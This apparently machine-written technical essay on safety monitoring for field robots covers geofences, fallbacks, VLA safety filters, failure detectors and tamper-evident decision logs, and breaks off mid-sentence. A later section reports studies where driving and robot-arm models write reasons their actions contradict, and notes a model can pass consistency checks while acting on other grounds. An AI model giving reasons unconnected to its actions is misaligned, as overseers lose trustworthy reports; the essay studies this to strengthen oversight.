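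A safety filter may find no permitted command, a case that is easy to overlook. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a robot-arm filter that logs this event and executes the planner's original command. That is acceptable in a research prototype, but on a sprayer it would remove the protection when it is most needed, so the default there has to be a fallback.

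### Choosing the fallback

A fallback is what the robot does when it isn't allowed to continue. For a tractor on level ground, stopping is usually right, because a stationary tractor with its tool switched off has little energy to cause harm. But it shouldn't stop on a road crossing or on a slope where the brakes may not hold.

A small drone that stops its motors while flying at 8 m/s and 30 m up would fall and land about 20 m further on, ignoring wind and air resistance. NASA (2020) ended flights near a boundary to study how such drones fall, including the effects of wind and of propellers that take time to spin down. A boat that stops its engine in a one-knot current drifts about 300 m in ten minutes, perhaps onto rocks or into a shipping lane. Holding position takes power and a working position fix.

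The right response also depends on what has failed. Ancel (2024) describes a NASA system for drones that treats loss of navigation, loss of the command link, an obstacle that is too close, and loss of control as separate contingencies. A second function ranks the available flight-mode changes and triggers one, automatically or through the pilot. The same four faults can be used to plan responses for other machines. The entries here are illustrative.

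| Fault | Sprayer | Small drone | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position fix | Shut the valve and stop | Descend slowly and land | Slow down and hold a compass heading away from shore |
| No radio link | Finish the row and return to the yard | Return to the launch point | Return to harbour, or hold position |
| Obstacle too close | Stop | Stop and hover | Turn away or reverse |
| Planner out of control | Independent brake | Parachute, or cut the motors | Cut the engine and drop anchor |

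A fallback can't depend on whatever has just failed. Returning to the yard is a good response to a lost radio link but a bad one to a lost position fix, because the robot needs to know where it is to drive back. It also helps to have several fallbacks in a set order. NASA describes its Safeguard system as having the drone first stop and look for another route, then make an emergency landing, and cut its power only if all else fails.

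### Safeguard, a monitor for drones

Safeguard is one of the best-documented monitors for outdoor vehicles. In *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues describe geofencing as conceptually simple: load the limits, navigate within them, identify an approaching breach and act to avoid it. Their example of a failure is a drone that flew away from Fort Huachuca in Arizona. Their slide also marks Bergen Peak, hundreds of kilometres away in Colorado.

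*SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes a Simplex arrangement. Most commercial drones run their geofence on the same processor as the autopilot, and both rely on the same satellites for position, so one fault can disable both. Safeguard is a separate device with its own positioning, which in the tests included a network of small ground transmitters that works without GPS.

Safeguard draws three boundaries for each zone. The hard boundary is the real limit. The terminate boundary lies inside it by a distance *ε*, the furthest the drone could travel after losing power. The warning boundary lies further in, at *ε* times an adjustable factor greater than one. Both inner boundaries move as the drone speeds up or slows down, because *ε* depends on its motion. When the drone crosses the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can still save the flight. If the drone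 goes on to cross the terminate boundary, Safeguard triggers a mechanism that doesn't involve the autopilot.

Two methods check whether the drone is inside its boundary. One draws a line outwards from the drone and counts how many times the line crosses the boundary; an odd number means the drone is inside. The other counts how many times the boundary winds around the drone. Young and colleagues also used formal methods (mathematical proofs about software) to verify the detection algorithms and to find awkward boundary shapes that might make them fail.

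In one series of flights, an eight-rotor drone repeatedly crossed the edge of a rectangular zone while Safeguard monitored the flights without being connected to the controls. There were no false alarms or missed detections. In another test, the drone had to follow a 200 m route above a road at 8 m/s, which the testers had deliberately planned to lead into a forbidden zone over a junction. At the first warning, the drone stopped and backed away. It tried twice more and backed away each time. The testers then simulated an autopilot that did not respond to the warnings. Safeguard triggered a landing at the terminate boundary, and the drone did not enter the forbidden zone.

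These are good results for the checking and switching, but the distance *ε* is less settled. Many of the flights landed the drone instead of cutting its power, to avoid damaging it. Young and colleagues also list wind as a factor that can make *ε* too small, as wet grass can for a ground robot. To account for wind, they were considering worst-case forecasts and a ban on take-off in strong wind.

Safeguard kept the drone out of the zone but didn't give it a better route, so the drone kept retreating and retrying a plan it could never complete. A sprayer in the same situation would drain its battery at the end of a row.

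### Monitors on robots driven by learned models

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Nobody can list in advance everything such a network might do, which makes an outside check more valuable. The tests described here used robot arms, mostly in simulation, so they are better evidence about the monitoring methods than about field robots.

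Filters work fairly well. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, added a barrier-based filter to π0.5, a widely used VLA model. The filter maps occupied space from depth sensors and applies the barrier condition at many points over the whole arm. In 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles, it raised the share without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. Task completion also rose, from 49.1% to 55.5%, probably because some collisions had been ending tasks early.

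About a fifth of that gain came from counting the object in the gripper as part of the robot. Without this step, the collision-free share was 76.7%. The same applies to farm machines, whose outline changes when they unfold a boom or hitch a trailer. A monitor that still uses the folded dimensions will not stop the boom from swinging over the footpath.

In one group of tasks, though, the filter nearly eliminated collisions but cut the task completion rate from 49.5% to 39.0%. Wilkinson and colleagues observed that the model sometimes kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching. The Safeguard drone had the same problem, and the remedy in both cases is to report the refusal to the planner.

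Agarwal tested a similar filter against moving hazards. With the filter, collisions fell from 65.6% to 27.3% of simulated episodes. The benchmark counts a collision whenever the hazard is displaced by more than a millimetre. On a physical arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It finished the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without. The physical sample is small, but the results point in the same direction as the simulation. The barrier calculation took about two milliseconds on a laptop processor, so a field robot could run it on board without waiting for a network.

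Failure detectors estimate whether the robot is about to fail at its task, even if it breaks no limit. An alarm can make the robot stop, backtrack or ask for help. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the internal signals of a VLA model, which tend to fall in a recognisable region when a task is going wrong. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, its two versions averaged 81 to 82 on familiar tasks and 77 to 78 on new ones. Another detector, Sentinel, checks whether successive movements are consistent and, in parallel, uses a vision-language model to judge progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that Sentinel caught over 97% of unknown failures in simulated and real tasks.

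Detecting a failure is useful only if the robot can do something about it. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recovery was possible by saving a simulated robot's complete state every few steps and trying different responses from each saved point. Of 66 failed episodes from one VLA model, 14 had a point from which simply carrying on would have had at least an even chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, put down what it held and backed off before resuming, raised this number to 34.

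The alarms were also late. In the 14 episodes, the last point at which carrying on was still promising came at a median of step 44 out of 220. One simple monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress, did so at step 133 on average. The recovery script also had limits. With a deliberately weakened model, it reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also worked out how many false alarms a monitor can afford if each alarm makes the robot stop and start the task again. The break-even rate is

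*f* = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × *S* ÷ *F*

where *p* is the share of attempts that fail, *S* is the average saving per failure from stopping early, and *F* is the cost of a false alarm. In this test *p* was 13.7%. With costs measured in resets, *S* was about 0.08 and *F* about 1.24, so *f* was 1%. The monitor's real false-alarm rate was 7.25%, which made the robot slower than it would have been with no monitor. Even a perfect detector that spotted every failure at once could have afforded only 2 to 3.3% false alarms across the two main tests. A plain timer that stopped every attempt at step 168 did better than the monitor.

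That result assumes failures do little harm. All of them were attempts that ran out of time, and the calculation leaves out the cost of damage. In the earlier example, a needless stop costs £10 and spraying the footpath costs £5,000. If one pass in 1,000 beside the path would go wrong, the break-even rate is about 50%, provided the alarm comes before the spray. A detector that is a nuisance when the only risk is a skipped tree could therefore be well worth having beside the path.

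A detector's advertised false-alarm rate also needs checking on site. *SAFE* sets its alarm threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses scores from past successful runs to cap the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm. The cap holds only if new runs resemble the old ones. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues built a detector in the style of *SAFE* and set its threshold for 5% false alarms, one version averaged 26.5% on new tasks. A threshold set in an orchard in May may have a similar problem in October, when the orchard looks quite different.

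### Wrong positions, old maps and lost links

Satellite positioning is least reliable in places where field robots often work. According to Wevolver, an engineering website, tall buildings, bridges, dense foliage and power infrastructure block or reflect satellite signals. A reflected signal travels further than a direct one, so the receiver calculates the wrong distance to the satellite. The developer of FusionCore, software that combines satellite fixes with other sensors, measured a typical error of 0.31 m on open ground and 5.5 m on a harder urban route with reflections. The urban error is more than twice the sprayer's 2.35 m buffer.

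Positioning software normally tries to reject bad fixes by comparing the jump in position with the receiver's error estimate. The FusionCore guide gives a rejection threshold of 16.27 for the squared ratio of jump to estimate. If the receiver reports an error of 3 m, a fix that is 6 m out scores (6 ÷ 3)² = 4, and the software accepts it. If the receiver reports 0.5 m, the same fix scores 144, and the software rejects it.

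The worst-case check partly covers the first case, because a reported error of 3 m also widens the buffer. The danger is a reported position that drifts gradually while the reported error stays small, as can happen when a machine drives along the side of a metal barn. No single jump is big enough to reject, and *U* stays small even though it no longer contains the true position.

Old maps cause a similar problem. Or's example is a warehouse robot whose map doesn't show a pallet. The planner proposes a shortcut through the aisle. The instruction is harmless and the speed is acceptable, but the robot drives at the pallet because no component checked the age of the map. In an orchard, the map might not show that a winter flood has cut a bank back by a metre.

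Agarwal found that the filter kept 82% of its benefit when the hazard was 25 mm from its recorded position, but only 28% at 50 mm. Checking the hazard's position again at regular intervals barely helped, because the software accepted a new detection only if it lay within 50 mm of the last one. When the hazard had moved farther, the software rejected correct detections and kept the old position. A satellite positioning filter that rejects large jumps can likewise reject the first good fix after a period of drift. Repeated rejections should count as evidence against the current estimate and eventually trigger a fallback.

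A lost link matters less if the monitor, the limits and the fallback are all on the robot, but the robot still can't ask for help. Each request for help therefore needs a deadline and a default action. For example, the robot could wait two minutes with the valve shut and then return to the yard.

A monitor that shares a sensor with the planner can also miss the errors that sensor causes. Suppose the planner gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, and a monitor with its own sensor misses one in 100 of those errors. The monitor then misses an error in about one decision in 100,000, or roughly one every two days at 57,600 decisions a day. If both use the same camera and mud on the lens causes the errors, the monitor may miss nearly all of them, or almost 58 a day.

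Some recent monitors save computing by using the VLA model's own internal signals. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that reads the model's attention, the internal weighting that shows which parts of an image the model is using. *SAFE* also depends on internal signals. These signals can reveal confusion that no outside sensor would detect. They offer poor protection against an object the model hasn't noticed, so such a monitor can reasonably supplement a geofence or a bumper switch but shouldn't replace either.

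### When every check passes

Or uses the term "silent failure" for a case in which the monitor authorises an action that the true state of the world would have ruled out, or that the evidence was too weak to justify. Nothing crashes and no alarm sounds. For example, if reflections from the barn shift the sprayer's estimated position by four metres, it can spray the strip beside the stream while every check shows it safely in row three and the log records it there.

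Tightening the limits helps only if the error is smaller than the extra margin. A more careful worst-case check doesn't help, because the true state lies outside the set it searches. Agarwal's filter failed this way in 6 of 624 episodes, when the model that names the hazard produced a plausible but wrong phrase, so the filter guarded against a different object. Overall collision rates did not reveal these failures.

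It helps to have measurements that can't be wrong for the same reason as the satellite receiver. The monitor can compare the satellite position with the distance the wheels have turned, the number of trees passed and the range to a post at the end of the row, and stop the robot if any of them disagrees. The tolerance has to be generous because the wheels may slip and the tree count may be off by one, but a four-metre shift would still show up. A physical bank would keep the robot out of the stream even if every sensor were wrong.

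Or's definition includes actions that turned out fine but relied on weak evidence, such as crossing the last few metres of a row on a position fix that was ten seconds old. These near misses are useful because an operator can find them later if the decision record includes the age and quality of the data. The record won't reveal a wrong position that looked good at the time, and operators usually need an outside observation to discover the error, such as scorched plants on the bank.

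Testing finds only some of these faults before they matter. *Simulation Didn't Teach us This* (Sood, 2026) draws on eight years of deployments of farm robots made by Burro, and reports sensor interference and changing greenhouse conditions that simulation had not predicted.

### Wrong choices inside the limits

Even with perfectly enforced limits, the sprayer could do its job badly. If it wrongly skips or sprays 2% of the time, it makes 1,152 wrong choices in an eight-hour day, and all of them can be inside the fence, under the speed limit and within the dose limit. Critics of bounded autonomy can fairly say that a geofence makes a robot look controlled while leaving most of its decisions unrestricted. The shipboard guns in Schraagen's chapter could engage a friendly aircraft while operating within all their settings.

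The objection is correct that limits cap the harm from a single wrong choice, or a run of them, but have little effect on how often the robot chooses wrongly. Capping the harm is enough if each mistake wastes a few pence of chemical or leaves one tree untreated, because somebody can find the pattern in the log and correct it. Failure detectors may catch some cases sooner, though the tests above suggest that their alarms often come too late and too frequently to be worth acting on for such small mistakes.

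Bounded autonomy isn't enough when one wrong choice does lasting harm and the robot's sensors can't tell it from a right one. Imagine a weeding robot in a meadow with a protected orchid that looks much like a common weed. The farm can fence off the known orchids, but the robot may destroy an unrecorded one without breaking any of its limits on zone, speed or tool, and the operator will learn of it from the log too late. If the farm can't set a limit that prevents this harm, it should either not let the robot remove plants there or have a person approve each plant before the robot cuts it.

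## Recording each decision

Most of the sprayer's wrong choices will fall within its operating limits, so the monitor won't stop them, and the farm can correct them only if the robot records its decisions. An ordinary software log isn't much help because it mostly holds error messages and debugging information, and skipping a tree by mistake produces no error message.

Recorders differ in when they store data. A flight recorder runs continuously. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) write in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* that larger aircraft first carried flight recorders in 1958 and that modern ones record more than 1,000 quantities. A car's event data recorder saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data when a crash triggers it. A decision log adds an entry each time the software makes a choice, with the evidence and the alternatives.

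If the sprayer passed a tree without treating it, a flight recorder would show that the valve was shut, but not whether the planner detected no leaves or the monitor blocked the spray. Those two problems need different repairs. An event recorder would store nothing, because missing a tree doesn't jolt the machine.

### The ethical black box

The best-known proposal for robots is modeled on the flight recorder. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) argued that every robot should continuously record its sensor readings and internal status. Without such data, they wrote, investigators will struggle to find out why a robot caused an accident, which makes it hard to hold anybody responsible, and the public is unlikely to trust robots. They called the box "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to deploy a robot among people without one.

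Winfield, van Maris and colleagues turned the idea into a draft open standard for social robots, which interact with people and include care robots and toys. One record describes the robot and names the person responsible for it. Another gives the number of stored entries and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest hold operating data, and when the storage is full, each new entry overwrites the oldest. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect how the robot behaves.

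An operating entry can include commanded and actual motor positions, battery level, touch and infrared readings, camera stills, sound clips and users' commands. It can also include a four-digit code for the robot's decision, with a written reason. Nearly everything in an entry is optional except the times and a checksum. In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot turns left and records the reason as "obstacle detected".

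A field robot would need to record more than the draft specifies. The draft has no field for position, rejected options or the limits in force, although manufacturers may add their own fields. It suggests storing motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds and a camera image every ten. Those intervals are sensible for a care robot but too long for the sprayer, which makes four decisions and travels 3 m in two seconds.

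The 2022 draft standard for an ethical black box covers only the data and its format. Winfield's Robohub post, *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), promised further versions, but none appears in *Publications and useful links*, the research project's own list, which runs to 2025. The idea has still spread to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), which includes the ethical black box among its recommended designs but warns that it is hard to decide what to measure.

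The RoboTIPS project also tested its recorders in staged accidents. In 2022, volunteers acted out an accident with a care robot, and two investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in it from the scene, the witnesses and the data. In a 2023 exercise, a software virus had changed a toy dog's behaviour.

A later exercise was more instructive because some of the equipment actually failed. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes two incidents staged in a mock warehouse. In one, a worker wearing a powered exoskeleton might have pushed a colleague during an argument. In the other, a box fell on the same worker. The recorder was meant to store 12 values a second, but a fault that day lost the muscle sensor readings. The remaining data showed no arm movement during the argument, which suggested there was no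 push, but the investigators couldn't be confident without the muscle readings.

In the falling box case, every recorded value dropped to zero at once, and the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. But a broken recorder could have produced the same zeros, so the exercise led to a recommendation for a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming only that the robot is switched on and working.

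### What a decision record contains

For each permission decision, Or lists the monitor's four inputs, the raw observations, the monitor's decision and any fallback. To change later behaviour, an operator also needs to know which options the planner rejected, what happened next, and which software and settings were running.

Here is one complete record with illustrative values. The sprayer started at 08:00 and is in its eighteenth row when the wind strengthens.

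| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,418 | Reveals missing entries |
| Time | 14 May 2026, 08:20:09.0 | Matches the entry to weather data and witnesses |
| Position and its error | Row 18, 41.0 m from the start; error up to 0.5 m; fix 0.1 s old | Shows where the robot might really have been |
| Sensor evidence | Image 2418, lens check passed; wind 3.6 m/s, error up to 0.5 m/s; slope 3%; speed 1.5 m/s | Lets a person judge the choice |
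| Options considered | Spray, skip | Shows what the planner could have done |
| Confidence | Spray 0.91, skip 0.09 | Separates close calls from clear ones |
| Limits in force | Wind 4 m/s; speed 1.5 m/s; slope 10%; edge buffer 2.35 m; 1,904 of 5,000 spray actions used | Shows what the robot was allowed to do at that moment |
| Monitor result | Driving authorised; spraying blocked, worst-case wind 4.1 m/s | Gives the rule that decided the matter |
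| Action | Drive on at 1.5 m/s, valve shut | Shows the command actually sent |
| Outcome | Flow meter 0.00 litres; tree 14 untreated | Shows whether the machine obeyed |
| Versions | Planner 3.2, foliage model 7, monitor 1.8, limits file 14, settings file 31 | Lets an engineer reproduce the choice |
| Link | Hash of record 2,417 | Exposes later changes |

The outcome of a decision is not yet available when the robot makes it. The flow meter responds within half a second, but an operator may discover scorched leaves a week later. The robot should store each later finding as a new entry that cites record 2,418, because anyone who could reopen the old record to add a result could also change the wind speed.

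Commands and results belong in separate fields. A leaking valve might release 0.04 litres after a command to stay shut, and a log of commands alone would omit the leak.

The confidence field is the most likely to mislead. The planner calculates the score itself, and a score of 0.91 is a true probability only if about 91% of the choices with that score turn out to be right. Few developers have checked this outdoors. The scores are still useful for deciding which entries to review first, since an entry with 0.52 for spraying and 0.48 for skipping is worth reviewing before one with 0.99.

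Recording the software and settings versions with each decision takes only a few bytes and makes changes in behavior easier to explain. If the sprayer starts skipping more trees, the cause could be the season, a dirty lens, a software update or a changed setting. The record doesn't need the full text of each settings file if one copy of every version is stored separately and nobody reuses a version number.

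### Choices not to act

A log of actions alone would omit every tree the sprayer wrongly skipped, and those errors are the easiest to correct. Developers are tempted to keep such a log because actions have effects and are less frequent than decisions not to act.

The example record also shows why a list of untreated trees isn't enough. Tree 14 would look the same whatever the reason it was skipped, but the right response depends on the reason. The robot didn't spray it because of the wind, so the right response is to go back on a calmer morning. If the planner had scored the tree 0.91 for skipping, the operator should check the image and perhaps the foliage model.

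You can't calculate rates from the log unless it also records when the robot didn't act. Suppose the sprayer treats 100 bare patches by mistake in a day. That's a poor result if it passed 200 bare patches and a good one if it passed 20,000, but you can't tell which happened from a log of spray actions alone. The log also needs to include requests for help that nobody answered and the monitor's refusals, for the same reason.

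A gap in the sprayer's log is ambiguous, like the exoskeleton's zeros. The sprayer may have seen nothing worth spraying for ten minutes, it may have been switched off, or its recorder may have failed. Because the sprayer makes a decision every half second, logging every decision also provides a heartbeat signal while it works. When it is parked, it needs a separate heartbeat, perhaps every minute.

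### How much to keep

A record like the one above is about 2 kB of text. The accompanying camera image might take 150 kB, so images would use most of the storage.

| | One decision | One day (57,600 decisions) | 200 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 2 kB | 115 MB | 23 GB |
| Images | 150 kB | 8.6 GB | 1.7 TB |

An inexpensive disk holds 1.7 TB, so a farm with one sprayer could keep everything. Moving the data is harder. Over a rural connection that uploads one megabit a second, a day's records take about 15 minutes and a day's images about 19 hours, so it is easier to copy them in the yard. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes a general-purpose robotic black box that engineers adapt to a new robot mainly through a configuration file. The plan for one fleet was to copy the black box's data to a central server whenever a robot returned to charge.

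If storage is tight, the farm should keep every text record but only some of the images. It should keep images from decisions that the monitor blocked or changed, close calls, decisions near the stream or path, and the ten seconds before and after an intervention (an idea borrowed from event recorders). It should also keep a random sample of the rest. If 5% of decisions fall into the listed categories and the farm keeps one in 50 of the others, about 4,000 images remain from each day. These take up 0.6 GB a day, or 120 GB over 200 days.

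The random sample is meant to catch errors that nobody anticipated, so it must not depend on the robot's confidence. The robot may misclassify dead leaves as live ones with high confidence, far from any boundary, and none of the other rules would select those images. If 1% of the unselected decisions were wrong in this way, a day's sample would contain about 11 of them.

Thinning should also wait, because damage to plants can take days to show. It makes sense to keep all the images for two working weeks, which takes 86 GB, and then thin them. Overwriting the oldest data automatically, as in the draft standard, is risky on a small card. With 64 GB of storage, the sprayer would start erasing Monday's images the following Wednesday, possibly before anybody had noticed the damage. An intervention or a complaint should therefore lock the relevant days against deletion. The law may also set minimum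 or maximum retention periods.

### Protecting the log

The log entries from just before an accident are the most valuable and the easiest to lose. Software often holds new entries in memory and writes them to disk in batches, so if a sprayer rolls into a stream, the last 30 seconds of entries may be lost. The recorder should write each entry immediately to storage that is separate from the planner's computer and in a sealed housing. A second copy kept in the yard preserves the log if the robot is stolen or catches fire.

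The draft standard's checksum detects accidental damage to a log entry, but anyone who deliberately changes the entry can calculate a new checksum. Deliberate changes therefore need different protection. If spray injures a walker, for example, the farm and the manufacturer might each have a reason to alter the recorded wind reading.

A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes completely if anybody alters a single character. Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, gives each record *i* the fingerprint

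*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*v*, *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁, *u*ᵢ)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function, *v* is the version of the format, *u*ᵢ is the content of the record and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the record before it. Somebody who changes the wind speed in record 2,418 also changes its fingerprint, which no longer matches the one stored in record 2,419. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate every later record.

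Li tested this on logs from 103 simulated runs of a humanoid robot. In each log, Li separately altered one record, deleted one, swapped two and duplicated one. The check caught all 412 changes, as any correctly built chain should. The more useful finding is that the chained log took 1.72% more storage than a plain log with the same content.

Writing was slow, though, because Li's prototype rechecks the whole chain before adding each record. The total work therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of records. Adding 500 records took 52 seconds, and at that rate of growth the sprayer's 57,600 would take about eight days. Li acknowledges that the prototype doesn't suit fast data. The obvious remedy is to store the last verified fingerprint and continue from there.

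Someone with full access to a chained log can replace all of it with a consistent forgery, or cut off the end, and the result will still pass the check. Better software can't prevent this, so the robot has to send its latest fingerprint to an outsider from time to time. The message is only 32 bytes long, short enough to get through on a connection far too weak for images.

The outsider should have no stake in the outcome of a dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for audit trails of AI software, criticises a commercial logging service because its proofs depend on trusting the company that runs the system, so they fail if that company is a party to the dispute. A farm could use its insurer or a public timestamping service. With an hourly message to the outsider, only records from the last hour could be changed without detection.

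*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) uses a Merkle tree instead of a chain. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until a single fingerprint is left. Proving that one record belongs to a day's 57,600 records takes only 16 other fingerprints, so the farm can show an inspector record 2,418 without handing over the rest. The system processed more than 130,000 entries a second in under 5 MB of memory, and the sprayer produces only two a second, so computing power isn't an obstacle.

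Clock errors are probably a more common problem. After a day, a cheap clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is off by 1.7 seconds, long enough for the sprayer to travel about 2.6 m. Satellite receivers supply accurate time only while they have a signal. The draft standard stores both the robot's time and the recorder's, which at least exposes any disagreement. Its worked example contains a "Run" command with the same timestamp as the "Halt" command eight entries earlier. This is surely a copying error, but an investigator who found it in a real log would have to work out whether the robot had restarted. Consecutive record numbers show the order of entries even if the clock jumps.

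### People in the pictures

A camera used to detect leaves beside a public footpath also photographs walkers, some of them at the same time every morning. The log tracks operators too, because it records who overruled the robot, how quickly and how often. Winfield, Webb and colleagues raise a similar concern about exoskeletons, which could monitor their wearers continuously.

The simplest way to protect privacy is to collect less data. The sprayer doesn't need a microphone, and its camera can point at the canopy. On the side facing the path, software can blur people before it stores an image. Blurring could destroy evidence if a walker is hurt, so the farm might keep encrypted originals for a few days and give the key to somebody other than the operator.

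Nobody may change the log, but the farm can delete a picture without breaking the chain if the record contains only the image's fingerprint and the image itself is stored separately. The fingerprint still proves that an image existed and would reveal a substitute.

### Decisions that can be run again

A good record lets an engineer feed the same inputs to the same software and see whether it makes the same choice. *CoreSense* (Li, 2026), a recent design by the researcher behind the hash-chained log, is built around this idea. It stores a robot's past failures and retrieves similar ones when the robot is about to act. A separate gate then checks whether the retrieved evidence fits the current task, how authoritative its source is, and whether it is out of date or conflicts with other evidence. The gate has four possible results: proceed, look again, abstain, or escalate to a person.

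Each decision record contains fingerprints of the input and the configuration, the identity of every past episode used, the claims the gate relied on, a reason code, and the result. Li ran each main experiment three times, and the decision files were byte-for-byte identical. Exact reproduction would be harder with a planner based on a large neural network, because many of these planners choose partly at random and the same calculation can differ slightly between processors. The record would also need to include the random seed and the hardware.

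The gate worked well in two tests that gave the software clean written labels instead of camera images. On 60 queries about a cable-handling task, CoreSense without the gate let 20% of the cases that called for caution go ahead, and with the gate it let none through. On 80 queries based on real robots' recorded episodes, the gate cut that share from 40% to zero. It blocked no normal case in either test. However, Li designed both the system and the tests.

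With real images the results were much worse. An AI model looked at frames from 40 recorded episodes, and the gate blocked all of them, both faulty and normal. Li then allowed a second camera view and accepted the model's verdict if its stated confidence was at least 0.8. This version still blocked 60% of the normal episodes and let 30% of the faulty ones through. A stricter threshold of 0.95, chosen on separate recordings, again blocked every episode. These results are some of the best evidence for distrusting the confidence field.

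Physical measurements helped detect protective stops. A detector using motor currents, speeds and temperatures from an industrial arm let no faulty cases through, but it blocked 36.1% of normal ones. The same approach did badly on lost grips, letting through 16.7% of faulty cases and blocking 69.7% of normal ones.

CoreSense never commanded a physical robot, so it is better evidence about record-keeping than about safety. Every record contained all the required fields, including the records of decisions that turned out wrong. An online version took about 1.3 seconds to retrieve a past failure, and the sprayer would make two more decisions in that time.

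### The robot's belief and the facts

Rerunning record 2,418 can confirm that a wind reading of 3.6 m/s leads to a closed valve, but not that the reading was accurate. Every sensor entry is an estimate, so a position error like the one beside the barn is logged as fact, and hashing preserves the error unchanged.

The exoskeleton investigators thought afterwards that they should have studied the data before interviewing witnesses, to ask better questions. But they also saw a risk in starting with the data, because incomplete logs can be both persuasive and misleading. For example, an interviewer who has just read that the position error was 0.5 m may not follow up when a walker remembers the sprayer being on the wrong side of the trees.

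The log should therefore include measurements that don't depend on the planner's model of the world, such as flow meter readings, the weight of the tank at each refill, readings from a nearby weather station, and images from a fixed camera at the end of the rows. If the logged spray adds up to 310 litres but the tank's loss in weight corresponds to 340 litres, something is wrong even though every individual record looks fine.

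### Reasons written by language models

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues included an optional reason for each decision, and gave the example of a simple robot that turned because a sensor detected an obstacle. Newer planners built on language models can fill the same field with fluent sentences. An operator might read "skipping because the branch is bare" as an explanation, when the planner may have skipped the tree because it had skipped the last five.

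Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found this kind of disconnect in driving models that write out their reasoning and then plan a path. They replaced the decision in one model's reasoning with an incompatible one from a different scene. Its driving score in simulation fell only from 92.38 to 92.17 out of 100. A version with neither camera images nor written reasoning scored 92.54, apparently by extrapolating from the car's recent movement. When Song and colleagues mirrored that movement history, the written reasoning still correctly supported a left turn, for instance, while the planned path went right. This happened in every sample they tested.

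Robot arms can show the same problem. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared one model's stated intentions to grasp or release with how its gripper moved just afterwards. The gripper moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and didn't noticeably move in 76.1%. Some of the cases without noticeable movement may be harmless, since a gripper that is already closed doesn't need to move, but the opposite movements are harder to dismiss. Replacing the reasoning with gibberish or removing it didn't significantly change how often the robot finished its task.

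Other models do act on the reasoning they write. Karnik and colleagues also studied Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. In one scene, the car was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow, but the model planned to drive on because the light for traffic going straight was green. When they substituted reasoning that mentioned the arrow, the car slowed to a stop. Correcting the model's reasoning while it drove cut the collision rate in difficult simulated scenes from 15.3% to 10.7%. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect in another driving model, whose navigation score fell from 72.1% to 11.8% when they gave it incorrect reasoning.

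Lin and colleagues then reversed the order, so that the model chose its action before explaining it, and it performed better. This is awkward for anyone who wants a truthful log, because an explanation generated after the action can't have caused it. If other developers adopt the design for its performance, the reason field will hold justifications written after the fact. The record should at least state whether the action or the explanation came first.

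A model that usually acts on its reasoning can still depart from it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues edited hazards into driving scenes for *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026). In one scene with an added cyclist, Alpamayo 1.5 output a plan to yield and then steered without slowing down. Another model's reasoning called for slowing down, but its planned speed increased.

Foutter and colleagues trained a planner to keep its observations, reasons and actions consistent. On unfamiliar German roads, the share of its outputs that passed all five of their consistency checks rose from 27.7% to 61.4%. Such checks are worth running on a log because a stated reason that contradicts the action is unreliable. But Foutter and colleagues point out that a model can pass them by computing its action in some other way and still giving a matching explanation. *Project Ariadne* (2026)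 reports that a language-model agent, tested outside robotics, reached practically the same answer as before even when forced to start from the premise that people don't cause climate change.

Because models differ so much, a farm or its supplier has to test the one it uses. This is fairly easy with the stored records. An engineer can take a few hundred of them, replace each written reason with its opposite, rerun the planner and count how often the action changes. If it rarely changes, operators should treat the reason as commentary and rely on the images, the option scores and the monitor result. The engineer needs to repeat the test after each model update, and can't run it in this form on a planner that writes its reasons after the action.

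The monitor's reason in record 2,418 is a more reliable explanation of the decision, because the code that wrote "worst-case wind 4.1 m/s" also compared 4.1 with the limit of 4 and kept the valve shut. The wind figure itself may still be wrong.

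## Auditing decisions and adjusting the robot

A log of 57,600 decisions a day improves the sprayer only if somebody reads part of it and changes something. In each review cycle, the operator picks out some records, judges each decision against evidence that didn't come from the planner, and looks for the cause of any errors. Somebody then changes a setting, a limit or the software, tests the change on old records, releases it, and checks the next few days' records to see whether the errors stop. Reviewing the records is hard because nearly every decision a reviewer sees will be correct.

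### Choosing which records to read

Reading one day's log would take 96 hours at six seconds a record. Computer security teams have the same problem. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey of AI tools for these teams, calls manual inspection of their logs impractical.

A random sample is the obvious alternative, but it is poor at finding rare errors. Suppose 0.1% of the sprayer's decisions are wrong, or about 58 a day. Reading 300 random records takes half an hour, and the chance that they include at least one wrong decision is

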